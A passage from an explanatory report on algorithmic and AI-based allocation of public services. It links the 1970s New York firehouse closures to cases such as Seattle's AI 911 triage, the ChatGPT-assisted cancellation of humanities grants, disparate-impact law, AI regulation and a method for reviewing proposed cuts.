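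Response time was also a proxy, but it failed in a different way. A minute meant the same delay in every neighborhood, whereas black patients tended to be sicker than other patients with the same medical bills. Obermeyer and colleagues found that error by comparing the algorithm's scores with medical records, but New York had no equally good record of the harm done by slow responses.

### AI in emergency services

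Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical 911 calls in 2023. The software, from the Danish company Corti, helped the department sort calls, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026). Danish research had found that Corti's AI recognized cardiac arrest faster than human dispatchers but raised more false alarms. The faster recognition could be worth the extra false alarms, since a cardiac arrest patient can die within minutes. But each false alarm may occupy a crew that someone else needs, which was also the problem with sending Engine 85 to rubbish fires.

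A system that works well on calls in Denmark may also do worse with the accents of callers in Seattle. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and that the department did not address the warning before it started using the system. Experts have called for the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. The department had used it for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). New Yorkers learned about the fire company closures before they took effect, though only days before.

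Bill Carey reports in *Survey* (2026) that 42 percent of American 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The survey's 740 respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Deciding where to station crews is closer to RAND's problem. The NYU team used its ambulance model to choose new waiting locations in a simulated area. This cut expected travel time by 14.5 percent and raised the share of calls handled by neighborhood ambulances from 41 to 55 percent. The gains held up when the researchers added errors to the predictions. That test is useful but, as with RAND's formulas, it checks one model against another, so the actual time saved can't be known until ambulances move to the new locations.

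New York's fire department is now working with Columbia University, where RAND recruited many of its analysts. In May 2026 they announced plans to develop dispatching and simulation tools to evaluate changes before the department makes them, according to Columbia's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026). The new work is about ambulances and hospitals rather than fire companies.

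Research on wildfires may fill one of the biggest gaps in RAND's models, which did not account for fires growing while crews were on their way. A team that includes Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington predicts how several wildfires would develop over two weeks with different numbers of crews, then calculates where to send the crews. Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026) describes this as research, and federal fire officials still direct the crews. One of them, Jason Fallon, said a model could miss, for example, that the people at the end of a road have no cars and need help to evacuate. Predictions of the largest fires are also uncertain because such fires are rare and there is little data on them.

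Outsiders can now check some results using data analysis of a kind the plaintiffs of 1974 did not have. *Emergency Equity* (Newton, Kumara and Griffin, 2021) used San Francisco's public records to compare 227,265 emergency calls by the income level of the caller's ZIP code. In the poorest group, 49 percent of calls got a response within five minutes, compared with 55 to 62 percent in the other three groups. The richest group was at 55 percent, so service did not improve steadily with income. The study did not adjust for other differences between neighborhoods, and it cannot explain the gap.

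### Feedback from past decisions

Predictive policing shows how a learned system can repeat old decisions. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 crimes a year, and the city sends 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. If each patrol records five crimes, the city will record 300 crimes in the first district and 200 in the second. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 and 40 again the next year, and the new records will make that split look correct. If the city instead moves ten patrols every year to whichever district has more recorded crime, the second district will have none after four years, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

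*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) showed mathematically that predictive policing software could keep sending police to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The Wallaces argue that closing fire companies in New York caused more fires, so the need for companies rose. In the policing example, by contrast, crime stays the same and only the records are misleading. New York's alarms mostly came from the public, and people could pull a street box whether or not the nearest firehouse had closed. If the Wallaces are right, alarms would have risen after a closure, and a model that assigned companies by alarms would have sent some back. Later, as buildings burned and residents left, alarms would have fallen and the model would have taken companies away again.

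One New York measure, the number of runs fire companies made, shared the problem seen in policing. Dispatchers sent extra companies to an alarm if any were free, so a planner who used runs to measure demand would have seen more demand wherever the city had already put more companies.

Amsterdam's model was open to the same problem because it learned from past investigations. If caseworkers had rarely looked closely at a certain kind of applicant, the records would contain few of that group's mistakes. A city can reduce this risk by checking some applications at random, so that part of its data does not depend on its earlier suspicions. To address the kind of feedback the Wallaces describe, a city would have to measure whether need increases after it cuts services, because random checks would not help with that.

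### Better prediction or more capacity

Even an accurate prediction is useful only if someone can act on it. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines whether an agency with limited money should improve its model or serve more people. The researchers used German records of 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, and trained a model to predict how long each newly registered jobseeker would stay out of work. About 15 percent of the cases lasted more than a year, which Germany counts as long-term unemployment.

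The model explained only 15 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical of such predictions. For an office with 10,000 new jobseekers, 1,500 of whom will become long-term unemployed, the results would be roughly these:

| Jobseekers the office can screen | Long-term unemployed found with the model | Found by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 | 150 |
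| 2,500 | 840 | 375 |
| 4,000 | 1,125 | 600 |

The model is clearly worth having, but the office would have to screen 40 percent of all jobseekers to find three quarters of those who need help most. With room for only 1,000 people, the office would have to leave out 500 of them even if the model were perfect.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two ways of improving the results with what they call the prediction-access ratio:

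PAR = gain from screening more people / gain from better prediction

The two steps must be the same size, such as screening one more percentage point of the population and explaining one more percentage point of the variation. A ratio of 2 means the extra screening finds twice as many additional people in need as the better prediction does. The agency should then expand screening unless it costs more than twice as much as improving prediction. If screening another percentage point costs 300,000 euros and improving the model by a point costs 200,000 euros, the cost ratio is 1.5, which is below 2, so the agency should expand screening.

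In their mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 when predictions are moderately good and the agency can screen no more people than the number in need. Most programs operate under these conditions. Better prediction matters most when a model explains almost nothing or is already nearly perfect. The German data were broadly consistent with these results.

They also tested a decision tree with at most four questions about each person. It found 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people in need than the complex model did. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker could follow it by hand. Governments that want a model their staff can recompute, as the fire department could in the 1970s, may therefore lose very little accuracy.

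These results are limited because the study counts a person as a success once the office has found them, whether or not the help works. It also assumes that selecting someone who did not need help does no harm, which is reasonable for job counseling but not for a fraud investigation. Wisconsin has used a model since 2012 to identify students at risk of dropping out of school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) found that the model ranked students' risk accurately, but could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation.

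New York faced the same trade-off between prediction and capacity. Adaptive response relied on predicting which alarms were false or minor. In November 1972 the city combined it with a cut in capacity, although it could have kept the companies and used the whole improvement to speed up service.

### Ranking people when budgets shrink

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines what happens to a ranking when there is less to give out. Under a strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until the money runs out. In an invented example, two groups of 150 people are divided among three categories of 100. Group X has 95 people in the top category, 50 in the middle and 5 at the bottom, while group Y has 5, 50 and 95.

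| Places available | Served in group X | Served in group Y | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 200 | 97% | 37% | 60 points | 2.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 3% | 60 points | 19 |

When the number of places falls from 200 to 100, the gap in percentage points stays the same, but members of group X go from 2.6 times as likely to get a place to 19 times as likely. An agency that reports only the gap would find no change. Moon and Guha contrast this with a weighted system, which gives each category a fixed share of the budget. Under that system, a cut reduces everyone's chances in the same proportion, as long as no category has more places than people.

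The larger ratio may be fair if the people in the top category really do have the greatest need, since the ranking is meant to serve them first. But an error in the ranking matters more as the budget falls, because fewer of the people scored too low still get a place. In New York's cuts in the 1970s, smaller crews spread the loss over much of the city, while the closures concentrated it in the places at one end of a ranking.

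### Does the New York story apply to AI?

Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI In Government* that the technology can be separated from the people who misuse it. The evidence partly supports this. The German model found more than twice as many people in need as random selection would have, and Corti's system recognized cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers did. New York's fire department also disbanded the union president's company after a strike, which a formula would have given it no reason to do. But random selection is easy to beat, and few of these systems have been tested against experienced staff over the same period.

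In *‘The names have changed, but the game’s the same’* (2021), Rodrick Wallace applies the history of the closures to AI, especially to systems that predict whether a defendant or prisoner will commit another crime. He says that the RAND models gave officials a mathematical excuse for destroying minority neighborhoods, and that AI will do the same. He attributes about 100,000 premature deaths to the closures and the devastation that followed, a figure that depends on the disputed claim that the closures caused the devastation.

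His best point is about the courts. He imagines an official telling a judge that a decision cannot be arbitrary because a mathematical model justifies it. Something close to this happened in *Towns v. Beame*, though not in *Maye v. Lindsay*. The VA's tool could be misused in the same way, because it gives a plausible written reason for each cancellation, even when it has found no information about the contract.

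Wallace's account of how AI becomes biased is less convincing. He argues that a capable system trained on American records will learn the country's racial hierarchy, just as game-playing systems such as AlphaStar, which reached the top level in the computer game StarCraft II, learned deep strategy from experience. The hospital model fits this argument fairly well, since it learned from unequal spending, but the Amsterdam model doesn't, because its bias reversed between the first test and the pilot.

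RAND's formulas did not learn from past decisions about who deserved service. The fire department looked for companies to close in areas with short response times, which would have led it to many poor neighborhoods even if every measurement had been accurate. Someone who checks only for biased data would miss this kind of error.

Wallace also thinks correcting such systems is pointless and that the people they harm need "countervailing power" instead. The hospital case shows that a correction can remove most of a measured bias, but someone first needs enough information to find the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues had the patients' medical records, Amsterdam answered a records request, and a source gave ProPublica the VA's list. The New Yorkers who sued in 1974 didn't have the department's inputs or the time to use them.

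## Legal and human checks on allocation systems today

The New Yorkers who sued over the 1974 closures would probably have a weaker discrimination claim today. They would need evidence that the city meant to treat minority neighborhoods worse, and several federal departments have repealed rules that let the departments act against unequal effects alone. But with enough time, the plaintiffs could still demand emails and spreadsheets and question officials under oath. Scholars and writers used such evidence to overturn a mass cancellation of federal grants in 2026. The new rules on AI would help the plaintiffs less, because most don't cover simple formulas, decisions about places, or both.

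### From effect to intent

In *Towns v. Beame*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York treated figures on who lived near the eight companies as enough to require the city to explain its choices, although it noted that nobody had accused officials of bad faith. Eighteen months later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) meant that plaintiffs could no longer rely on such figures alone to require an explanation.

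Washington v. Davis concerned Test 21, a written exam of vocabulary and reading for applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force. Applicants needed at least 40 points out of 80, and black applicants failed four times as often as white ones. Nobody had shown that high scorers made better officers, though the trial judge found that the test was relevant to police training. An appeals court ruled that the gap violated the Constitution unless the department could prove that the test measured job performance. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official act is not unconstitutional solely because it burdens one race more than another, and that challengers must also show a discriminatory purpose.

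The justices worried that the appeals court's rule could force judges to strike down a whole range of ordinary laws, because many taxes, license fees and public services weigh more heavily on poor people, and so on the average black resident. The worry is reasonable for fire companies too, since almost any list of closures falls harder on some groups than on others. But Judge Cannella's 1974 rule was much milder, because the city could satisfy it by giving a neutral reason. Since *Davis*, a city with a list like O'Hagan's may not have to explain it in court at all.

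The justices also named some of the lower-court decisions they disagreed with, including *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw*, a case on unequal municipal services. Cannella had cited *Hawkins*, and the appeals court had followed it in *Beal v. Lindsay*.

Judges can still treat unequal effects as evidence of purpose, alongside everything else, and some patterns are very hard to explain any other way, such as a county where no black person ever serves on a jury. Suppose a third of New York's fire companies served mainly minority areas in 1974. A random draw of eight companies would include seven or more from those areas about once in 400 draws, but five or more about once in 11. The plaintiffs' witnesses put the number at seven and Cannella suspected it was no more than five, so better census evidence could have changed how suspicious the list looked. Even seven might not have proved purpose, because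 O'Hagan's search for short response times could explain the pattern without reference to race.

### The repeal of the federal rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 offered another way to challenge unequal services. It bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. For decades, federal departments read the ban to cover practices that had a discriminatory effect, even without proof of intent. The Justice Department's rules applied this test to how programs were run and, from 1973, to where facilities were located. Under rules like these, a fire department that took federal money could in principle have faced an investigation over which firehouses it closed.

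In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue to enforce the federal rules on unequal effects, known as disparate impact, which left enforcement to federal departments. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever it could, and that December the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its rules.

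Other agencies followed in 2026. In June, the Department of Homeland Security's *Rescinding Portions of DHS Title VI Regulations* (2026) made the same change for the department and for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which gives grants to local fire departments. The health department acted on July 24, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), and the Education Department did so the same month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In September, a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities, according to Dickerson's *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (2026).

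The Department of Homeland Security argued that the old rules pushed recipients of federal money into the discrimination that Title VI forbids, because an official who fears liability for a racially uneven result has to count people by race and may then adjust the decision to make the numbers look better.

That can happen, but officials can respond in other ways. In the example of districts A and B, a city that found its closures falling mainly on minority areas could minimize total travel time instead of equalizing average response times. The closure would then move from A to B. Neither rule uses race, and the check for unequal effects would only have given the city a reason to reconsider its measure.

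The department also objected to the cost of investigating effects that a recipient might not otherwise know about. That cost would be small for a list of eight fire companies, but the objection is stronger for a program with thousands of separate decisions, where the cost would be far larger.

Some of the old protection remains. Federal officials can still use figures on unequal results to help prove intent to discriminate, and under Homeland Security's rules, recipients of its funding are still supposed to have data on the race and ethnicity of the people they serve. A future plaintiff might therefore find better figures than the ones Cannella had to read in an afternoon.

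### New York State's different course

New York State has moved in the opposite direction. On December 19, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed two laws that wrote disparate impact into the state's human rights law. One covers employment (Bloomberg Law, *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law*, 2025) and the other covers housing (BillSponsor, *New York Assembly Bill 4040*, 2025). New York's courts had already accepted disparate impact claims (Dobre, Kaufman and Parkins, *New York State Human Rights Law Amended to Include Disparate Impact*, 2026), so the employment law changed less than it might seem to.

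In New York, a hiring exam like Test 21 would have to meet a stricter standard than the one the Supreme Court applied in 1976, but a firehouse closure probably would not. Residents could argue that losing a fire company is housing discrimination because it makes their homes less safe, but a court would have to read the housing law broadly to agree.

Employment law gives workers a protection that the residents lack. An employer has to prove that a practice is related to the job and meets a business need that a less discriminatory alternative could not. Under a similar standard in 1974, the city would have had to show that no other set of closures could save the same money with less effect on minority areas. Cannella wrote that the plan was consistent with using the least restrictive alternative, but his opinion does not mention any other list of companies to close.

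### Would the new rules on AI cover a closure?

Rules on AI can require an agency to test or disclose a system before anyone proves discrimination. Whether they would have applied to the 1970s closures depends on how they define AI and which decisions they cover.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight for uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, and systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and ambulances. It is aimed at systems like Amsterdam's welfare model and Seattle's call-sorting software.

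The square-root law would probably fall outside the EU AI Act, whose definition of AI targets systems that infer how to produce their results rather than rules that people wrote in full. The travel-time formula's status is more arguable, since Kolesar estimated its constants from data. But even a learned model might not face the Act's high-risk duties if a city used it only to choose firehouses to close, because that is neither dispatching a crew nor deciding one person's benefits. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the ones for this list until as late as December 2027.

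A White House budget office memo issued on April 3, 2025, covers only federal agencies. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. A decision about places rather than individuals could qualify if it affected safety. A formula that only follows rules written by people would not qualify, nor would anything a city fire department did on its own.

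Among current rules, New York City's apply most closely to a case like the fire company closures. Since 2022, Local Law 35 has required city agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use. The law covers predictive analytics that help with decisions about the public's safety or access to city services, but exempts basic tools such as calculators and spreadsheets.

In November 2025 the City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of three laws that City & State (2025) counted as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists them as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195. Local Law 188 creates an office of algorithmic accountability. The office is to assess a tool's risks before an agency uses it, run a website for public questions and comments, and set up a way to receive complaints (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction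 199*, 2024).

The second law requires the office to set basic standards for "public-impacting artificial intelligence," and the third requires a public list of the AI systems the office has assessed (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives*, 2025).

An early version of the bill for the new office, *Int. No. 199* by Gutiérrez, Hanif and colleagues, took its definition of an algorithmic tool from the city's existing code. Under that definition, the office could probably assess a program like RAND's firehouse-siting model. A fire officer's spreadsheet calculation using the square-root law might be exempt, even if it led to the same company being closed. The other two laws refer to artificial intelligence, which may be an even narrower category.

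| Rules | A simple formula | A decision about places |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not covered | Covered for dispatching crews, probably not for closing a firehouse |
| US budget office memo | Not covered | Possibly covered, but only at federal agencies |
| New York City's laws | Unclear, since calculators and spreadsheets are exempt | Probably covered if an algorithmic tool helps make it |

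An assessment before use would have greatly helped the people who sued in 1974. Rider's allocation model existed by 1973, so a public review could have given them about a year to study the method instead of sixteen days.

### The humanities grants that ChatGPT helped to sort

The best recent evidence of what a lawsuit can uncover comes from *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case in the court that decided *Towns v. Beame*. In early April 2025, the government canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026) ruled that the cancellations were unlawful.

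President Trump had told agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable, by how closely it touched on those subjects. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the selection. Neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "immigrants" and "equality" and made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

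Fox then returned to the grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation under 120 characters, and he did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they could shed light on Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that had nothing to do with diversity.

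Fox's question was likely to flag grants by mistake, because almost any work in the humanities relates "at all" to some group of people. He asked it only about grants that the staff had cleared. Nobody used ChatGPT to look for grants that the staff had wrongly flagged, at least in the stage that McMahon describes.

The judge ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that the DOGE officials had no legal authority to make them. Her 143-page ruling bars the administration from enforcing the cancellations, according to CBS News.

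*Washington v. Davis* was much less of an obstacle here than it would be for a firehouse closure. The officials had written their criteria down, so the plaintiffs did not have to infer a purpose from statistics. The officials' search terms named groups of people, and Fox admitted in sworn testimony that the labels on his lists were subjective. O'Hagan's affidavit named only neutral criteria, and the 1974 plaintiffs never saw any internal papers that might have shown others.

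The argument about authority would not have helped in 1974 either. DOGE was making decisions about NEH grants that Congress had assigned to a chairperson advised by a council of 26 private citizens. But nobody seems to have doubted that O'Hagan had the authority to close a fire company.

The ruling does not depend on ChatGPT's mistakes, although they made the process look careless. A better model would not have made the cancellations lawful, because even a perfectly accurate list of grants related to DEI would have come from officials without authority and singled out projects for their viewpoint.

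The plaintiffs also had much more time. The ruling came about thirteen months after the cancellations and was based on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The delay was hard on some of them. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, said that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job for a $60,000 grant, which it canceled before the grant period began. A grant can still be useful a year late, but a ruling thirteen months after a firehouse closed would not help people whose homes had burned in the meantime. Objectors to a closure would therefore also need a temporary order like the one in Philadelphia.

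### Home care in Arkansas

An earlier case in Arkansas was closer to an ordinary budget allocation, with no sign that anyone wanted to punish a viewpoint. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to set the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Many people lost hours, including some whose health had not improved, and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on their behalf.

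The litigation revealed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. But the state's courts ruled against the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove discrimination or even that the formula was bad.

Each of them also knew how many hours of care they had received before and after, and could describe what they could no longer do. People near a closed firehouse lack this kind of evidence. A resident may not have a fire for decades, and the added delay may be only seconds, so the harm shows up mainly in records covering many fires.

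### Can human reviewers catch mistakes?

Having a person make the final decision is not a sufficient check on an allocation system, though officials often cite it as a defense. O'Hagan's officers and DOGE's employees made the final decisions in their cases. It matters more that the reviewer has information the system lacked and is free to act on it.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the short descriptions in the spreadsheet but no applications or project websites. They had little more information than ChatGPT did. Even so, anyone who read ChatGPT's explanation for the plastics project could have seen that something was wrong. Fox was also looking for more grants to cancel, so he had little reason to question it when ChatGPT answered yes.

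Experiments suggest that people are poor judges of an algorithm when they know little about the case. In work published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score. The participants could not reliably tell how accurate the score was, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. However, they were not trained officials and had no personal stake in the answers.

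Trained staff did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers screen reports of child abuse and neglect with the help of a risk score. A technical fault gave them wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with the details of the call and the family's records. Because the fault was an accident and not a controlled experiment, the study cannot separate the value of that information from the value of the workers' training.

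A reviewer can also make a system's decisions worse. Suppose the system produces 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A well-informed reviewer who corrects 60 of those and wrongly overturns 2 percent of the 900 correct ones leaves 58 errors. A poorly informed reviewer who corrects only 20 and wrongly overturns 5 percent of the correct ones leaves 125, more than the 100 there would have been without review.

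The share of recommendations that a reviewer accepts is a poor measure of how well human review works. Adam Wolfson, acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities, testified that chairs accepted the advice of the agency's council more than 90 percent of the time. That rate was reasonable because outside experts and staff had already studied the applications, but it would have been alarming if the chairs had been accepting one-line answers from ChatGPT.

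Green has argued that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a poor system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool that nobody should trust, assign someone to approve its results, and blame that person when it fails. *Towns v. Beame* fits part of this argument, because O'Hagan's sworn account of his staff's care made the model look well supervised. The model also made the officers' choices look scientific.

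Removing human reviewers would not improve a bad system, and the screeners in Allegheny County did avoid some mistakes. This supports keeping reviewers who have been shown to help, but it does not justify using a system that is unsafe without them. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job it has given them. For a fire department, that would mean checking whether its officers can spot a bad closure on a list before relying on them to stop one.

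## Reviewing a proposed allocation system, step by step

A resident, auditor or council member can check a model's list of cuts without fully understanding the model. The eight steps below mostly test the decision officials want to base on the model's output, so they work for a desk-calculator formula as well as a language model. The examples again use districts A and B, whose numbers are all invented.

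The reviewer should start by asking for documents. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has a useful list that includes the source of the data and its known faults, the other models the department tried, its tests for bias, and who is responsible for what. The guide is for systems that help decide individual cases, but most of the list applies equally well to firehouses. The guide also treats earlier work on a system as a possible conflict of interest. By that standard, Homer Bishop was not an independent judge of the models when he testified for New York in 1974.

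### Name the outcome and the value judgment

The proposal should state what the service is meant to achieve and who gets priority when there isn't enough of it. A fire department might aim for the fewest serious fires or for equal waits in every neighborhood. If the proposal uses a proxy such as travel time, it should explain why the proxy is a good one.

Official targets need the same scrutiny. London's fire brigade aims for the first engine to arrive in an average of six minutes. Anthony Mayer's *Review of Resourcing of the London Fire Brigade* (2016), written for the city's new mayor, points out that up to half of all responses could take longer than six minutes without breaching the target.

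Reviewers should be suspicious of anyone who claims that a proposal is both the fairest and the safest. Between districts A and B, fairness favors closing a company in one and safety favors closing a company in the other, so a person who claims both has probably not calculated the effects of each closure.

### List the options missing from the model

When New Haven looked for a fire company to close, the siting model's results favored closing Engine 9, which would have saved about $750,000 a year. The fire chief then suggested cutting a medical unit and a special fire unit instead, so the city's consultants looked at the medical crews, which the original question had left out. These crews were busy only about 15 percent of the time, and the fire companies were busy even less. The medical crews had also trained as firefighters.

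Swersey and colleagues proposed pairing medical crews with fire companies so the same people could answer both kinds of call. The final plan saved $1.4 million a year, nearly twice as much as closing Engine 9. The researchers estimated that the average medical travel time to any point in the city would fall from 3.24 minutes to 2.65. But some fire companies would go out with three firefighters instead of four while their medical partners were on another call.

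The siting model only compared firehouse locations, so nobody could have found this plan by running it more carefully. If every option in a proposal is a closure, and someone fixed the number of closures before the analysis began, the reviewer should ask what else would save the same money. For A and B, the city could at least work out the cost of changing crews' hours or sharing a company between the districts.

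### Recompute the list under another objective

The first version of the example ignored busy companies, which Kolesar's travel-time formula subtracts from the total. Suppose that A has an average of three companies out on calls and B has an average of 0.3.

| Invented figures | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies now | 8 | 4 |
| Free on average | 5 | 3.7 |
| Average distance now | 0.537 miles | 0.624 miles |
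| Average distance with one company fewer | 0.600 miles | 0.730 miles |
| Fires a year | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra fire-miles a year | 380 | 106 |

A fire-mile is one extra mile of travel to one fire. Allowing for busy companies more than doubles A's loss from the first version's 176 fire-miles, but raises B's only from 93 to 106.

A city that wants equal trips would still close a company in A, because A's trips would average 0.600 miles afterwards and B's already average 0.624. A city that wants the least total travel would close one in B. The argument over values matters little when both objectives produce much the same list. Here the objective effectively determines which neighborhood loses a company, so officials should have to defend their choice of objective in public.

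Thomson made two maps from the same New York records. Her map of response times made the closures proposed in 2011 look fairly harmless, but her map of serious fires made many of them look dangerous. An agency that says it cannot rerun its model with a different objective is in a worse position than New York in 1974, which could rerun Rider's program for very little money.

### Show who bears the loss

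Averages for large areas can hide the people who lose most. In 2016 only two London boroughs missed the six-minute target, but Mayer found that 242 wards (the small electoral districts inside boroughs) missed it, 26 more than before the 2014 closures.

Very small areas have the opposite problem. The London Fire and Emergency Planning Authority's *Statement of Assurance 2014/15* (2015) warns that only three wards had a fire or more every week, so one slow trip can change a ward's average. The Mayor of London's *MD2020 Review of Resourcing of the London Fire Brigade*, which commissioned Mayer's work, says that response times rose in over half of the wards after the cuts, but chance alone would make them rise in about half even if nothing had changed. The reviewer needs several years of data for the blocks around each closure, and the incomes, race and housing of their residents.

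Reviewers can also compare the proposal with the agency's other plans. According to Thomson, New York's fire department planned to concentrate building inspections in the neighborhoods at greatest risk of serious fires. About a year later, it proposed closing companies in many such neighborhoods. Officials who describe a neighborhood as high-risk in one document and well supplied in another should explain how both can be true.

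### Vary the assumptions

The reviewer still has to convert fire-miles into an estimate of harm. RAND's figure of 5 percent more serious fires per mile could mean a rise of 5 percentage points or a relative rise of 5 percent.

Newer evidence comes from Montagna, van den Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of fire department response time on fire damage in the Netherlands*. They found that the probability of large damage rose by about 1 percent with each extra minute. Here are the three possibilities for A and B, reading the Dutch figure as one percentage point and allowing 1.7 minutes per extra mile:

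| Assumed harm | Extra fires a year in A | Extra fires a year in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 more fires in 100 become serious per mile | 19 | 5 |
| The serious share, normally 5 percent, rises by a twentieth per mile | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 more fire in 100 causes large damage per minute | 6 | 2 |

The estimates vary widely, but before rounding, A loses about 3.6 times as much as B in every row. Closing a company in B would do more damage only if each mile did more than 3.6 times as much harm there. That could happen if B were remote, because a minute added to a very long trip may matter more than a minute added to a short one. VU Amsterdam's *Research confirms* (2025) reports that after ten minutes, each further minute counts twice as much toward the risk of total loss.

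All three rows also assume that the closure causes no new fires. If the Wallaces are right about contagion and fires in A rise by 5 percent, there would be 300 more a year. If 3 to 7 percent of those are serious, as in RAND's data, there would be 9 to 21 more serious fires. That is about as many as the longer trips cause on the first reading of RAND's figure, and roughly ten to twenty times as many as on the second, more likely reading. The new fires would also keep companies busier, raising the extra travel to the original 6,000 fires from 380 miles to about 450.

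Nobody has measured whether closing a fire company raises the number of fires by 5 percent. But an error of that size in the predicted number of fires could matter far more than any improvement to the travel formula, so a reviewer should ask what evidence the city has that closures won't change that number.

A small error in an estimate can change which company closes. Under RAND's 1972 rule, area A can lose a company if an average of three of its companies are busy, because it would still be better served than area B. If the true average is above 3.3, a tenth higher, area A can't lose one. An agency hasn't really tested its list of closures if it gives only one best estimate, or varies only the assumptions that can't affect the list.

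### Stage the change

A city that closes fire companies in stages can correct mistakes before it repeats them, and it can fairly compare districts that have lost a company with those that haven't yet. Suppose a city plans to close one company in each of ten similar districts. It draws lots, closes five in January and closes the other five a year later. During that year, the average response time near the first five rises from 5 minutes to 5 minutes 30 seconds. Near the five that are still open, it rises from 5 minutes to 5 minutes 10 seconds, perhaps because of traffic. The closures therefore added about 20 seconds, but the city would have overestimated the effect at 30 seconds if it had only compared times before and after the first closures.

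This method is called difference-in-differences. Drawing lots matters because officials would otherwise tend to start with the easiest closures, which would make the later ones look safer than they are.

The waiting districts also have to be far enough away that they don't lend engines to the first five. *Police infrastructure, police performance and crime* (2025), a study of London's police stations, had a similar problem. Stations that stayed open gained officers, so every small area of the city had a change in its distance to a station, its number of officers or both, which left no unaffected area for comparison.

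Researchers can also compare affected places with similar ones after closures. Blesse and Diegmann (2018), in *Police reorganization and crime*, matched German municipalities that lost a police station with others that did not. They found no effect on theft overall, but closures did give car thieves more opportunity. A study of fire companies could also miss harm if it counted apartment fires together with rubbish fires.

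New Haven introduced its plan cautiously. The department tested the paired crews during July and August 1991, then started with three pairs instead of the planned four, partly because the union still strongly opposed the plan.

OMB, the White House budget office, exempts federal agencies' AI pilots from its minimum safeguards if they are limited in size and length and the agency's chief AI officer has approved them. Where possible, people must also be able to opt out. Residents can't opt out of losing their nearest fire company, so a trial closure needs a firm end date to distinguish it from a permanent one.

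### The ten London closures

London closed ten of its 112 fire stations on a single day, January 9, 2014, rather than in stages. Two days earlier, the chairman of the fire authority had promised in London Fire Brigade's *Brigade will remain world class and Londoners will still be safe* (2014) that the city would keep its fast emergency response.

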